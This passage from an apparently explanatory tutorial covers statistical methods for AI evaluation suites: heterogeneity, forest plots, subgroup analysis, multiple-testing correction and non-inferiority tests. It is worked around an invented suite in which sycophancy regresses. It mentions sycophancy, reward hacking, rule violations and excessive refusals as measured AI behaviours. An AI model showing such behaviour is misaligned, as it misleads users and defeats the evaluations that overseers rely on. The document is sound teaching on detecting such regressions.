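and the observed −8 lies 5.7 of these standard deviations below the mean.

Medical researchers sometimes use this method to find a flawed trial. A developer should also check an outlying evaluation for scoring errors, but if the score is correct, the outlier may be the most important result in the suite. Reporting the pooled effect without it would hide the regression.

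The method can fail when two evaluations regress together. If the suite had a second sycophancy evaluation, also at −8, I² would be 93%, and omitting either of the two would lower it only to 89% because the other would still cause much of the disagreement. An analyst can avoid this by omitting whole groups of related evaluations. Ma and colleagues did something similar when they estimated how much of the disagreement between software agents depended on the software framework. For one feature, the number of turns in a run, the framework accounted for 64% of the variation, and the figure stayed between 53% and 80% whichever framework they omitted.

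### Two applications to AI systems

Ma and colleagues also provide real examples of a high I² with agreement about direction and a lower I² without it. For each combination of language model and framework, they calculated a rank correlation between a feature of the agent's runs and success. They gave it a positive sign when successful runs had less of the feature. These are the results for four features in the 119 combinations with enough data:

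| Feature of a run | Average correlation | Combinations where less was better | Combinations where more was better | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | +0.32 | 111 | 4 | 91% |
| Share of actions spent exploring code | +0.02 | 61 | 44 | 89% |
| Share of turns with errors | +0.01 | 47 | 48 | 69% |
| Share of errors soon followed by another | +0.05 | 76 | 13 | 45% |

Ma and colleagues used the conventional cut-offs for I², which put the number of turns in the most inconsistent category and the error rate in the moderate one. Yet shorter runs were more successful in almost every combination, while the direction of the relationship between error rate and success varied. The high I² for turns reflects differences in how strong the relationship was. A developer could reasonably expect shorter runs to be a good sign in a new framework, but could not reasonably adopt another team's limit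 on the number of turns.

Ma and colleagues added counts of positive and negative correlations because I² does not show direction. They overstate the case when they argue that these counts, unlike I², do not depend on how precise the estimates are, since noise would also split the signs about evenly if the true correlation were zero everywhere. The evidence for real disagreement about error rates comes from combining I² with the average correlation. An I² of 69% suggests that most of the spread is real variation rather than noise, and with an average near zero, that variation falls on both sides of zero.

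The other application concerns solved examples in a prompt. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, gave GPT-5.2 twelve types of task in each of five subjects. The model had to infer a hidden quantity from data and use it in a textbook formula. It attempted 50 problems of each type without examples and 50 with ten examples, which showed inputs and correct answers but no working. The change is to the prompt and not to training, but the data have the same structure as a suite, with one effect per task. Jang and colleagues pooled the effects within each subject with a DerSimonian–Laird random-effects model:

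| Subject | Plain average change (points) | Random-effects average | I² | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | −15.7 | −12.8 (95% CI −19.0 to −6.6) | 91% | −62 | none |
| Chemistry | −6.2 | −5.3 (p = 0.24) | 95% | −56 | +66 |
| Geoscience | +13.3 | +13.1 (95% CI 1.0 to 25.2) | 95% | −24 | +74 |

In chemistry, the examples raised the score on an electrochemistry task from 12% to 78% and lowered it on another from 100% to 44%. Of the twelve tasks, three improved, five got worse and four did not change. The average decline and the lack of a significant effect in the random-effects model therefore both describe the examples' effects poorly. A simpler test on the individual answers found the decline significant (p = 0.007) because it ignores the variation between tasks. Its result applies at most to these twelve tasks, which vary too much to establish an average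 for other chemistry tasks.

Subjects with similar I² values had very different results. I² was 91% in economics, where no task improved, and 95% in chemistry, where some tasks had large gains and others had large losses. Geoscience also had an I² of 95% and a significant average gain, yet accuracy on a rock-dating task fell from 56% to 32%. The confidence interval for geoscience implies a τ of about 20 points and a prediction interval from roughly −35 to +60. Someone who relied on the average and added examples to a new geoscience task could easily make the model worse.

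As a check, Jang and colleagues dropped the two most extreme tasks in each subject. The plain average for chemistry fell from −6.2 to −8.4. The gain in geoscience shrank from 13.3 to 4.6 points, so two tasks had accounted for most of it.

### Reading a forest plot

A forest plot shows the individual effects along with the summary. It has one row per study, or in this case per evaluation. A square marks the measured effect, a horizontal line through it shows the confidence interval, and a vertical line down the chart marks zero. At the bottom, a diamond shows the pooled effect, with its confidence interval as the width. This is the invented suite as a simple forest plot, in percentage points:

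```
CAPABILITY                            : |
  Mathematics                         : |       ----#----        +12
  Coding                              : |     ----#----          +10
  Science questions                   : |   ----#----            +8
  Instruction following               : | ----#----              +6
SAFETY                                : |
  Jailbreak resistance                : |    ----#----           +9
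  Factual honesty                     : |  ----#----             +7
  Avoiding reward hacking             : |---#----                +4
  Avoiding sycophancy       ----#---- : |                        -8
Pooled effect                         : |<====#====>             +6
95% prediction interval        [......:.|....................]   -9 to +21
                             -10        0        +10       +20
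```

Each # stands for a square, and the angle brackets enclose the diamond. The vertical line of colons marks a decline of 2 points, the largest that the developer in this example has agreed in advance to accept.

In the top row, the effect on mathematics is +12, with an interval well to the right of zero. The effects on coding, science and instruction following are slightly smaller but still clearly positive. Among the safety evaluations, jailbreak resistance and factual honesty resemble the capability results. The interval for reward hacking begins almost at zero, so this gain is the least certain. The interval for sycophancy lies entirely to the left of both zero and the accepted decline.

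The diamond lies to the right of zero and is wider than the interval in any row, because the evaluations disagree so much that their average is less certain than any single effect. In most forest plots the diamond is narrower, and *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 5* describes the forest plot as a visual demonstration of how pooling increases precision. The prediction interval extends well past zero on the left, so the average gain may not carry over to the next evaluation.

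### Design choices that keep a regression visible

All rows need the same orientation, so that a positive change always means improvement. If the sycophancy evaluation reported the rate of sycophantic answers, the regression would appear as +8, on the same side as the gains. The rows also need a common scale. Drawing capability results on an axis from −15 to +15 and safety results on one from −50 to +50 would make an 8-point decline look smaller than a 4-point gain.

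The order of the rows matters because people read position very quickly. *Meta-analytic rain cloud plots* (Fitzgerald, Khella and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual practice of listing studies by author or year because it wastes the vertical axis. Sorting all eight evaluations by effect would put the regression at the bottom but mix capability evaluations with safety evaluations. Sorting within each domain, as above, keeps related evaluations together and still puts each domain's worst result last.

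An interval entirely to the right of the line for the accepted decline rules out a larger decline with reasonable confidence, while one that crosses the line does not. In *Charting the landscape of graphical displays for meta-analysis and systematic reviews*, Kossmeier, Tran and Voracek (2020) list a similar design from 2007, with limits of equivalence, among the 208 types of graph they found.

Many forest plots omit the prediction interval. Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012) observe in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses* that analysts usually draw the same diamond for common-effect and random-effects models, so the chart does not summarize the variation between studies. Hurley addresses this by drawing a narrow diamond for the confidence interval and a wider one for the prediction interval. Separate labeled rows, as in the chart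 above, are harder to confuse.

Squares cause misunderstandings because their area usually represents a study's weight in the average. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which fewer than 60% of education decision-makers could identify the study with the most weight, or the one they should trust most. The most common wrong answer was the least precise study, which has the widest interval. Its long line attracts attention even though its square is small.

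Sizing squares by weight has a further drawback in a safety report, because weight reflects precision, not the seriousness of a harm. A sycophancy test with few questions would get a small square even if it showed a dangerous decline. The sizes also depend on the statistical model. If the sycophancy evaluation had a standard error of 0.5, its square would have 16 times the area of the others in a common-effect plot, but only about 1.1 times their area in a random-effects plot with τ² estimated by the Paule–Mandel method. Squares of equal size avoid these problems, and the intervals already show the precision.

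Fitzgerald and colleagues propose a different chart for general readers. It shows each study as a dot, places more precise studies higher and omits confidence intervals. In an experiment with college-educated adults, it improved scores by 0.34 standard deviations compared with a forest plot and by 1.07 compared with a bar chart. The questions mainly tested whether people could interpret a body of evidence as a whole. Omitting the intervals is a serious drawback for someone looking for regressions, because they can't tell from the chart whether a decline on one evaluation is larger than noise. The poor result for bar charts is still relevant to AI developers, who often use them to present benchmark scores.

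Finally, the axis has to extend far enough to show the worst result. Plotting software often lets the user cut off the axis and mark anything beyond it with an arrow. If the axis for the invented suite began at −5, the −8 and most of the sycophancy interval would disappear, leaving only a short line with an arrow at the edge. A reader could easily mistake this for a small or imprecise decline. Printing the effects in a column beside the plot, as above, makes this mistake less likely.

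## Subgroup analysis and its errors

When the effects in a suite differ by more than noise, subgroup analysis can help show which kinds of evaluation improved least or got worse. It splits the suite into groups and compares their pooled effects. Common splits are between capability and safety, chat and agentic tasks, or different languages. A split can reveal changes that an average hides. When Hawkins and colleagues trained a Llama model in Hindi, its compliance with harmful requests rose in English but fell in Hindi. The fall offset most of the rise, so average compliance across the two languages rose by only 3 points.

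### Capability against safety in the invented suite

The four capability effects in the invented suite average +9 and the four safety effects average +3. Whether the difference of 6 points means anything depends on its standard error. The effects have a variance of 6.7 within the capability group and 58 within the safety group, so

SE(difference) = √( 6.7/4 + 58/4 ) = 4.0

The difference is 1.5 standard errors, which gives p ≈ 0.14, or 0.19 with Student's t distribution. The developer can't conclude that this kind of training helps capability more than safety.

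Tests like this have little power, meaning they often miss real differences. If the true difference were 6 points, a suite of this size would produce a significant result only about a third of the time. To raise that to 80%, the developer would need about 14 evaluations of each kind, not just more questions in the existing eight.

A common-effect test has a standard error of 1.4 and gives p ≈ 0.00002, but that result applies only to these eight evaluations. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) warn in the *Cochrane Handbook* chapter *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* that common-effect comparisons of subgroups have a high risk of false positives.

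Even a well-powered test would not have revealed the −8 regression, because the safety average was +3. A narrower group can have the same problem. The average for factual honesty and avoiding sycophancy is −0.5, which looks like no change.

### Meta-regression

Meta-regression expresses a split as an equation:

y_i = β₀ + β₁x_i + u_i + e_i

Here x_i is 1 for a safety evaluation and 0 for a capability evaluation, u_i is the true variation that the split doesn't explain, and e_i is measurement error. In the invented suite, β₀ is 9 and β₁ is −6. The estimated variance of the true effects falls from 34 to 28, so the split explains about 17% of the heterogeneity.

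The characteristic x can also be a number, such as the average length of a conversation. An analyst can include several characteristics at once, but Deeks and colleagues advise having at least ten studies for each. By that rule, eight evaluations are too few for any meta-regression, and 53 would allow at most five characteristics.

Using the baseline score to test whether training helps most where a model was weakest can mislead, because the effect is calculated from that same score. If the baseline model happened to do badly on an evaluation, its score is too low and the effect too high, so noise alone can make training appear to help weak areas most. Medical researchers have the same problem when they relate a treatment's effect to the risk in the control group, and they need special methods to correct for it.

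### Groups chosen after seeing the results

ISIS-2 was a trial of treatments for suspected heart attacks in 17,187 patients, half of whom took aspirin. Within five weeks, 804 patients in the aspirin group and 1,016 in the placebo group had died of vascular causes. Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis* describes how editors at the *Lancet* asked for a table of results by subgroup. The investigators agreed on condition that its first line compared patients by star sign.

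Patients born under Libra or Gemini appeared to do slightly worse on aspirin, with 150 deaths against 147 on placebo. Among patients born under the other ten signs, 654 died on aspirin and 869 on placebo. Twelve signs make 66 possible pairs, so it is not surprising that one looked bad by chance.

A developer could make the same mistake with the invented suite by noticing the −8 and then dividing the evaluations into those with and without social pressure from a user. The seven without it would average +8, and a test of the difference would look impressive because the developer had chosen the groups to isolate the outlier. "Training fails under social pressure" might be a good hypothesis, but testing it requires new evaluations.

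### Significant in one group but not in another

*Aspirin for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* reports that aspirin reduced ischaemic strokes, which result from a blocked artery, by 23% in women (p = 0.01) but had no significant effect in men (p = 0.93). This is weak evidence that the effect differs by sex. A direct comparison of the two estimates gives p ≈ 0.17, because the estimate for men is too imprecise to rule out a similar benefit. *Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding* discounts a similar subgroup result. Aspirin appeared to halve the risk of ischaemic stroke in people aged 85 and over, with a confidence interval that just excluded no effect, but there were only 38 such strokes and the test for a difference between age groups gave p = 0.15.

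In the invented suite, the random-effects interval is 4.9 to 13.1 for capability and −9.1 to 15.1 for safety. The safety interval includes +9, the capability average, so these intervals don't justify the conclusion "improves capability but not safety."

### Too many splits

In ISIS-1, an earlier heart-attack trial, the drug atenolol reduced deaths within a day or so of treatment. *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, by EBCTCG, a group that pools breast cancer trials, reports the results when investigators divided the ISIS-1 patients by star sign. The early benefit was significant only for Leo, or only for Scorpio when they counted deaths over the first week.

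Analysts can split a suite by domain, format, language, grader, length or publication date. With ten unrelated splits and no real differences, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 is 40%. Analysts can correct for the number of tests or label some of them as exploratory. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* does both, correcting its main tests and treating separate analyses of individual benchmarks as exploratory. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments in which people work with AI, reports a separate meta-regression for each characteristic of the participants, tasks and working methods. It treats the differences only as descriptive because the characteristics overlap and it does not correct for multiple comparisons.

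### Groups that differ in more than one way

Overlap is a problem even with a single split. Deeks and colleagues give the example of bone marrow transplants for leukaemia, where success may appear to depend on the sibling donor's age. It probably depends on the patient's age instead, and siblings tend to be close in age.

In AI evaluation, safety tests may be open-ended conversations while capability tests are multiple-choice, so a difference between the groups could come from the format. Changing the format alone moved sycophancy scores by about 20 points in Gringras's scaffolding study. Differences in difficulty can have a similar effect. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers a large collection of agentic benchmarks, reports that 75% of the variance in scores lay between benchmarks, mainly because some are much harder than others. Effects may vary less than scores do,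 but if the safety tests are easy, their scores have little room to improve.

The best remedy is to change one feature and keep the rest the same, for example by translating one test into several languages, but even this can fail. *PowerBench* (2026) examines how 24 models respond to requests that would shift power, in eight languages. One model refused 86% of the requests in Swahili and 8% in English, and another refused 48% and 18%. The researchers considered both models' Swahili responses unusable, so the high rates are poor evidence of greater caution in Swahili. The main conclusions were the same whether the researchers excluded these models entirely or only their Swahili responses, although one test for German and one for Hindi changed in statistical significance.

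### From evaluation averages to individual items

A pattern across evaluations may not hold for the items within them. Suppose that two evaluations in the invented suite contain both short and long conversations:

| Evaluation | Share of long conversations | Effect on short | Effect on long | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | +9 | +14 | +10 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | 80% | −12 | −7 | −8 |

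In both evaluations, the training works 5 points better in long conversations than in short ones, but someone who saw only the first and last numbers in each row would conclude that it works badly in long conversations.

The medical equivalent is to relate a treatment's effect to the average age of the patients in each trial. Deeks and colleagues note that the relationship across trials can be the opposite of the relationship within every trial. Analysts who have individual patients' data can still make this error if they mix the two relationships. *Nonlinear effects and effect modification at the participant-level in IPD meta-analysis* cites a review of meta-analyses that used such data. Most of the meta-analyses that described their methods adequately had failed to separate the two relationships correctly. A developer normally has every item's result, and so can compare long and short conversations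 within each evaluation before combining the differences.

### Conditioning on what the training changed

Medical statisticians call a subgroup "proper" if its members share a characteristic they had before treatment, such as age, and "improper" if membership depends on something the treatment may have changed. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2009) discusses a small trial of lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Among the patients still available at six weeks, 8% of those on lorcainide had severe arrhythmia, compared with 38% of those on placebo, and the investigators called the drug effective. But nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. The lower arrhythmia rate could mean that the drug suppressed arrhythmia or that it killed the patients most prone to it.

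Refusing to answer is the language-model equivalent of dying before the measurement. Suppose a baseline model answers 100 health questions, 80 of them soundly. The intervention model refuses the 20 hardest questions and answers the other 80 as before, 72 of them soundly. If the analyst drops refusals, the score rises from 80% to 90%, although no answer has improved.

*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) warns that social scientists often distort their results by discarding observations based on post-treatment variables. *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) illustrates three remedies with an experiment in which election officials received emails from people with Latino or non-Latino white names. Fewer officials replied to the Latino names (64.8% against 70.5%), so comparing the friendliness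 of the replies meant comparing different kinds of officials.

One remedy is to redefine the outcome so that it includes every case. When Coppock scored a missing reply as unfriendly, the gap in friendliness grew from a nonsignificant 3.5 points to a significant 6.1. For the health questions, the effect is −8 if refusals count as failures and +12 if they count as successes, so the developer has to decide which refusals are appropriate.

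Another remedy is to calculate the best and worst cases that the missing answers allow. In Coppock's example, these were +65 and −66 points, a range too wide to be useful.

The third is to compare only cases that would produce an answer under either condition. This is hard with people, whom a researcher can observe under only one condition, but a developer can put the same question to both models. There is no change on the 80 health questions that both models answer. Jagadeesh and colleagues made this kind of comparison for OpenAI's beneficial-trait training. This method shows whether answers improved where both models gave one, but it excludes any harm or benefit from the refusals themselves.

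Discarding refusals is common in AI research. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) trained models to sound warmer and removed refusals from most of its tests. On 14,000 medical exam questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama refused 633 times before the training and 50 times after it. The bias here is limited, because even if the warm model had answered all 633 of those questions wrongly, its error rate would have risen by at most 4.5 points.

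Including refusals in the scores does not help if the scoring method treats them as good answers. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested for bias with questions about people of different nationalities. In one dataset, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans but only 20 of 60 about Americans. A dictionary-based measure rated the completed answers about North Koreans 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans. Including refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, because the dictionary contains few of the words in a polite refusal. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside the scores for completed answers.

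### Differences in size and differences in direction

In a quantitative interaction, the effect differs between groups in size but not direction. In a qualitative interaction, the effect is positive in one group and negative in another. The capability and safety averages, +9 and +3, differ quantitatively, while the effects on mathematics and sycophancy, +12 and −8, differ qualitatively. Switching from percentage points to log odds can remove a quantitative difference but not a qualitative difference between individual evaluations, because a fall in the pass rate is a fall on both scales.

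A qualitative interaction occurs when the direction of a treatment's effect differs between subgroups. Gail and Simon, who devised a test for these interactions in 1985, considered them usually more important for medical practice than interactions in which only the size of the effect varies. Deeks and colleagues say that qualitative interactions are rare in medicine, which is an argument for relying on the overall effect. There is less reason to assume that they are rare in a suite of evaluations that measure different behaviours.

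The Gail–Simon test compares the evidence for gains with the evidence for declines. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a software manual, gives the calculation:

Q₊ = Σ (y_i / s_i)² over the gains

Q₋ = Σ (y_i / s_i)² over the declines

Q = the smaller of Q₊ and Q₋

Q is large only if there is strong evidence in both directions. For k groups, the p-value is

p = Σ P(χ²_h > Q) × B(h; k − 1, ½), for h from 1 to k − 1

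where χ²_h is a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom and B is the binomial probability of h successes in k − 1 tries. Treating each evaluation in the invented suite as a group gives Q₊ = 122.5 and Q₋ = (−8/2)² = 16. Q is therefore 16 and p is about 0.003, which is good evidence that the training raised some scores and lowered others. Applied to the capability and safety averages, the test gives Q = 0 because both are positive.

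The test can easily miss a moderate regression. With eight evaluations, Q has to reach about 9.3 for p < 0.05, so if only one evaluation declines, with a standard error of 2 points, the decline must be at least about 6 points. A decline of 5 points would not be significant, although its 95% interval, −8.9 to −1.1, excludes zero. The test also assumes independent groups, but all the effects in a suite come from the same two models.

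### Judging whether a subgroup claim is credible

Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, describe a checklist known as ICEMAN. "Effect modification" is another name for a difference between subgroups. The version for meta-analyses has eight core questions. Here they are in a form adapted to evaluations, with answers for the claim that the invented intervention helps capability more than safety:

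| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the comparison use items within the same evaluations? | No |
| If so, is the difference similar from one evaluation to the next? | Not applicable |
| If not, is the number of evaluations large? | No, only eight |
| Did the developer correctly predict the direction in advance? | No prediction |
| Does a direct test make chance an unlikely explanation? | No, p ≈ 0.14 |
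| Did the analyst try few splits, or allow for their number? | Yes, one split |
| Did the analyst use a random-effects model? | Yes |
| Did the analyst avoid arbitrary cut-off points? | Not applicable |

Users then rate the claim's credibility on a scale from very low (roughly, a less than 25% chance that the difference is real) to high (more than 75%). The capability–safety claim deserves a low or very low rating. The rating depends on all the answers together, so a claim with a tiny p-value can still have low credibility if the analyst tried dozens of splits.

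Schandelmaier and colleagues don't yet know how accurate ICEMAN's ratings are, because researchers very rarely try to replicate subgroup findings. They designed ICEMAN only to assess claims that subgroups differ, so a low rating does not show that the groups are alike, though it is easy to read it that way. *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria*, for example, rates a difference between rural and mixed settings as having "very low credibility, very likely no effect modification", but then adds in the same notes that ICEMAN is not intended to rule out a true difference.

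### Claims of benefit and claims of harm

Most advice on subgroups is meant to prevent false claims of benefit, such as a company's announcement that a failed drug works in left-handed patients. Sceptics hold that the overall result is usually the best guide to the effect in each group. This is clearly right for Libras and Geminis in ISIS-2. If we applied it to the invented suite, our best estimate of the effect on avoiding sycophancy would be +6.

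A compromise is to move each measured effect towards the average according to how noisy it is:

adjusted effect = μ + τ² / (τ² + s²) × (y_i − μ)

With standard errors of 2, the adjusted effect on sycophancy is −6.5, still a clear regression. With standard errors of 6, the estimate of τ² falls to 2 and the adjusted effect becomes +5.3, so the regression disappears because the developer asked too few questions. Applying the sceptical position to harms can therefore hide them, which is especially dangerous when a developer has an interest in not finding them.

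Medical researchers face a similar problem with rare side effects. *Ischemic Benefit and Hemorrhage Risk of Ticagrelor-Aspirin Versus Aspirin* found no subgroup of stroke patients with a significantly different risk of major bleeding. The investigators urge caution because there were few bleeds overall, so the result can't establish that the risk is the same for everyone.

The star-sign warning also applies less directly to sycophancy than it first appears, because it concerns one outcome, death, in arbitrary groups of patients. ISIS-2 also tested streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots. Streptokinase reduced vascular deaths from 1,029 to 791, but seven patients who received it had confirmed brain haemorrhages, compared with none on placebo. ISIS-2 reported the haemorrhages as a separate harm, despite their small number and the large overall benefit. Avoiding sycophancy is likewise a separate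 outcome with its own data, so the developer can take its decline seriously without first showing that it differs from the other evaluations.

Some scepticism about apparent harms is still necessary, because a large suite will produce some by chance. If the training had no effect, at least one of eight independent evaluations would still show a decline of two standard errors or more about 17% of the time. For a single evaluation named in advance, the figure is about 2%. A 4-point decline in avoiding sycophancy is therefore much stronger evidence if the developer had already identified sycophancy as a concern. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* recommends specifying the expected direction as well as the characteristic. The developer should still report an unexpected decline and label it as unexpected. A decline of four standard errors, like the −8,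 would appear by chance in only about one suite in 4,000.

Replication can settle many of the remaining cases, and it is much easier for AI developers than for doctors, who would need a new trial. A developer can write new sycophancy questions to check whether the decline was specific to the old ones, and retrain both models with different random seeds to check whether it was due to chance variation in training. Until those results arrive, the reasonable response to a possible harm is to delay the release or restrict the model's use, but the developer should confirm a possible benefit to one group before advertising it.

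## Testing whether a single evaluation has regressed

A developer who checks one evaluation for a decline can mistake noise for a regression (a false alarm, or type I error) or mistake a real regression for noise (a missed regression, or type II error). A test's power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. A false alarm about sycophancy may lead to a few weeks of unnecessary retraining, while a missed regression reaches users.

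### False alarms and missed regressions

A conventional two-sided test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If training had no effect on any of 53 evaluations, such tests would flag about 2.7 on average, half as gains and half as declines. If the evaluations are independent, the chance of at least one false decline is 74%.

Missed regressions are also common. With a standard error of 2 points, the test detects a true decline of 4 points only about half the time. It reaches 80% power when the true decline is 5.6 points, or 2.8 standard errors. With a standard error of 6 points, the decline must be about 17 points to reach the same power.

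Tests based on individual questions make better use of the data. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, describe one for checking whether a cheaper-to-run version of a model has deteriorated. Their exact one-sided McNemar test uses only the questions on which the two versions differ. If neither version is better, each of these questions is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is therefore

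p = probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses

where b is the number of questions lost and c the number gained. Suppose a model loses nine of 100 questions and gains one, a net decline of 8 points. The p-value is 0.011. If it loses 28 and gains 20, the net decline is again 8 points, but p is about 0.16.

Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute for a paired comparison. On the rule-breaking benchmark by Li and colleagues, Grok 4.20 committed violations in 62.8% of runs (95% interval 48.7 to 76.2) and a small Qwen model in 43.8% (30.0 to 57.5). The intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference on the same scenarios is 5.2 to 32.9 points, so the difference is significant.

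### Correcting for many tests

The simplest way to limit false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, k. Holm's method is slightly more powerful and gives the same protection. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. All the p-values before that one are significant.

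The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the k p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value of rank i with i × 0.05/k. The analyst finds the largest i for which the p-value is at or below this threshold, then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

In the invented suite, with standard errors of 2, all eight effects survive both methods. The weakest, the gain in avoiding reward hacking, has p = 0.046, which just meets the last threshold of 0.05. The plain Bonferroni threshold, 0.00625, would exclude it. The methods differ when the data are noisier. Here is the same suite with standard errors of 4 points, as if each evaluation had about 160 questions:

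| Rank | Evaluation | Effect | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mathematics | +12 | 0.0027 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | Coding | +10 | 0.0124 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | Jailbreak resistance | +9 | 0.0244 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | Science questions | +8 | 0.0455 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | Avoiding sycophancy | −8 | 0.0455 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | Factual honesty | +7 | 0.0801 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
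| 7 | Instruction following | +6 | 0.1336 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | Avoiding reward hacking | +4 | 0.3173 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction for multiple comparisons, five effects are significant, including the decline in avoiding sycophancy. Only mathematics remains significant under Holm's method, and only mathematics and coding do under Benjamini–Hochberg, so the sycophancy regression is not significant after either correction.

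Holm's method keeps the probability of even one false finding in the suite below 5%, however the tests are related. Benjamini–Hochberg instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those called significant. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways, and it applies only to the list of significant findings as a whole. If a developer reports 36 significant gains and four significant declines, about two of the 40 may be false, and both could be among the declines.

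Correction is especially likely to miss a regression when only one evaluation has regressed. Suppose the true score for avoiding sycophancy falls by 6 points, the measured change has a standard error of 2, and 52 other evaluations don't change. An uncorrected test detects the decline 85% of the time. Under either correction method, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/53, or about 0.0009, and the decline meets that threshold only 38% of the time.

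If the same training clearly raised 30 other scores, the thresholds would be less strict. The chance of detecting the decline would rise to about 47% with Holm and 79% with Benjamini–Hochberg, which Jagadeesh and colleagues used for their 53 evaluations. So whether a decline in avoiding sycophancy counts as significant depends partly on how many unrelated scores went up.

A developer can avoid this by naming a few critical evaluations in advance and counting a decline on any of them against the training, whatever the average shows. A one-sided test of a single critical evaluation would detect the 6-point decline 91% of the time, and a Bonferroni correction for four critical evaluations would reduce this to 78%. The developer can apply a stricter correction to the remaining evaluations, because their main use is to suggest what to test next.

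Kübler and colleagues also propose tests for whether any evaluation in a suite has declined. Their pooled test combines the lost and gained questions from every evaluation. Their "max drop" test finds the decline that is largest relative to its noise and compares it with simulations in which nothing changed. In synthetic experiments, the pooled test was more powerful when every evaluation declined, and the max-drop test was more powerful when only one did. On the invented suite, the pooled test would not detect a decline because the average rose.

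The two tests gave different results for a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its weights stored at lower precision. Its overall score on 25,282 questions was 0.11 points below the original's, with p = 0.21 for the pooled test and p = 0.014 for max drop. This may be a regression on one evaluation that the overall score hides. But Kübler and colleagues tested 13 altered models, so one p-value of 0.014 could also be due to chance.

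### Why "not significant" does not mean "no regression"

A non-significant result can mean that nothing changed or that the evaluation was too small to detect the change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for nine kinds of disallowed content. GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 on six of them, but the card describes the two models as on par and most of the regressions as not statistically significant. It doesn't identify which regressions are significant or give the number of prompts.

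On extremism, the share of acceptable answers fell from 100% to 92.5%. If the test had 40 prompts and each model answered each one once, the drop would mean three failures against none, giving a two-sided p-value of 0.25. With 80 prompts, it would mean six against none, and p would be 0.03. The same percentage drop could therefore be statistically significant or not, depending on the number of prompts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said "performs comparably" meant "no statistically significant difference", but a test with very few prompts would nearly always satisfy that definition.

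Such inconclusive comparisons are common. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones, the data were insufficient to detect a difference or to rule out one of 2 points. Singh also examined 16 published claims that compression had left quality essentially unchanged, and none had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible.

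Xu and Wu avoid the problem in their study of OpenAI upgrades by dividing items with no reliable change into two classes. An item is "practically equivalent" if the confidence interval for its change lies within ±20 points, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 56% of the instruction-following prompts were practically equivalent and 25% were inconclusive. A report that listed only significant changes would not have distinguished the two groups.

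### Non-inferiority and equivalence

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that any decline is small. The developer first sets a non-inferiority margin, m, which is the largest decline that would still be acceptable. The new model passes if

effect − 1.96 × SE > −m

or, in other words, if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above −m. In an ordinary test, small evaluations favour the developer because they seldom reveal a regression. Here they count against the developer, because a wide interval can't exclude one.

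With a margin of 3 points, slightly looser than the 2 points in the forest plot, the possible results include these:

| Result | 95% interval | Significant decline? | Decline of more than 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding sycophancy, SE 2 | −11.9 to −4.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoiding sycophancy, SE 3.5 | −14.8 to −1.2 | Yes | Unresolved |
| Avoiding sycophancy, SE 6 | −19.8 to +3.8 | No | Unresolved |
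| Avoiding reward hacking, SE 2 | +0.1 to +7.9 | No | Ruled out |
| A change of −1 point, SE 0.4 | −1.8 to −0.2 | Yes | Ruled out |

With a standard error of 2, the sycophancy result fails outright because its entire interval lies below −3. With a standard error of 6, the model is not significantly worse, but the developer has not shown it to be safe. With the earlier standard error of 3.5, which allows for variation between training runs, there is good evidence that the training method increases sycophancy, but not that the decline exceeds the margin. In the last row, the decline is real but small enough to accept.

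An equivalence test sets a limit on change in both directions. Analysts usually perform two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between −m and +m. Equivalence tests are useful for behaviours such as refusal, where a large change in either direction could be unwelcome. A non-inferiority test is enough for sycophancy, where only an increase is a concern.

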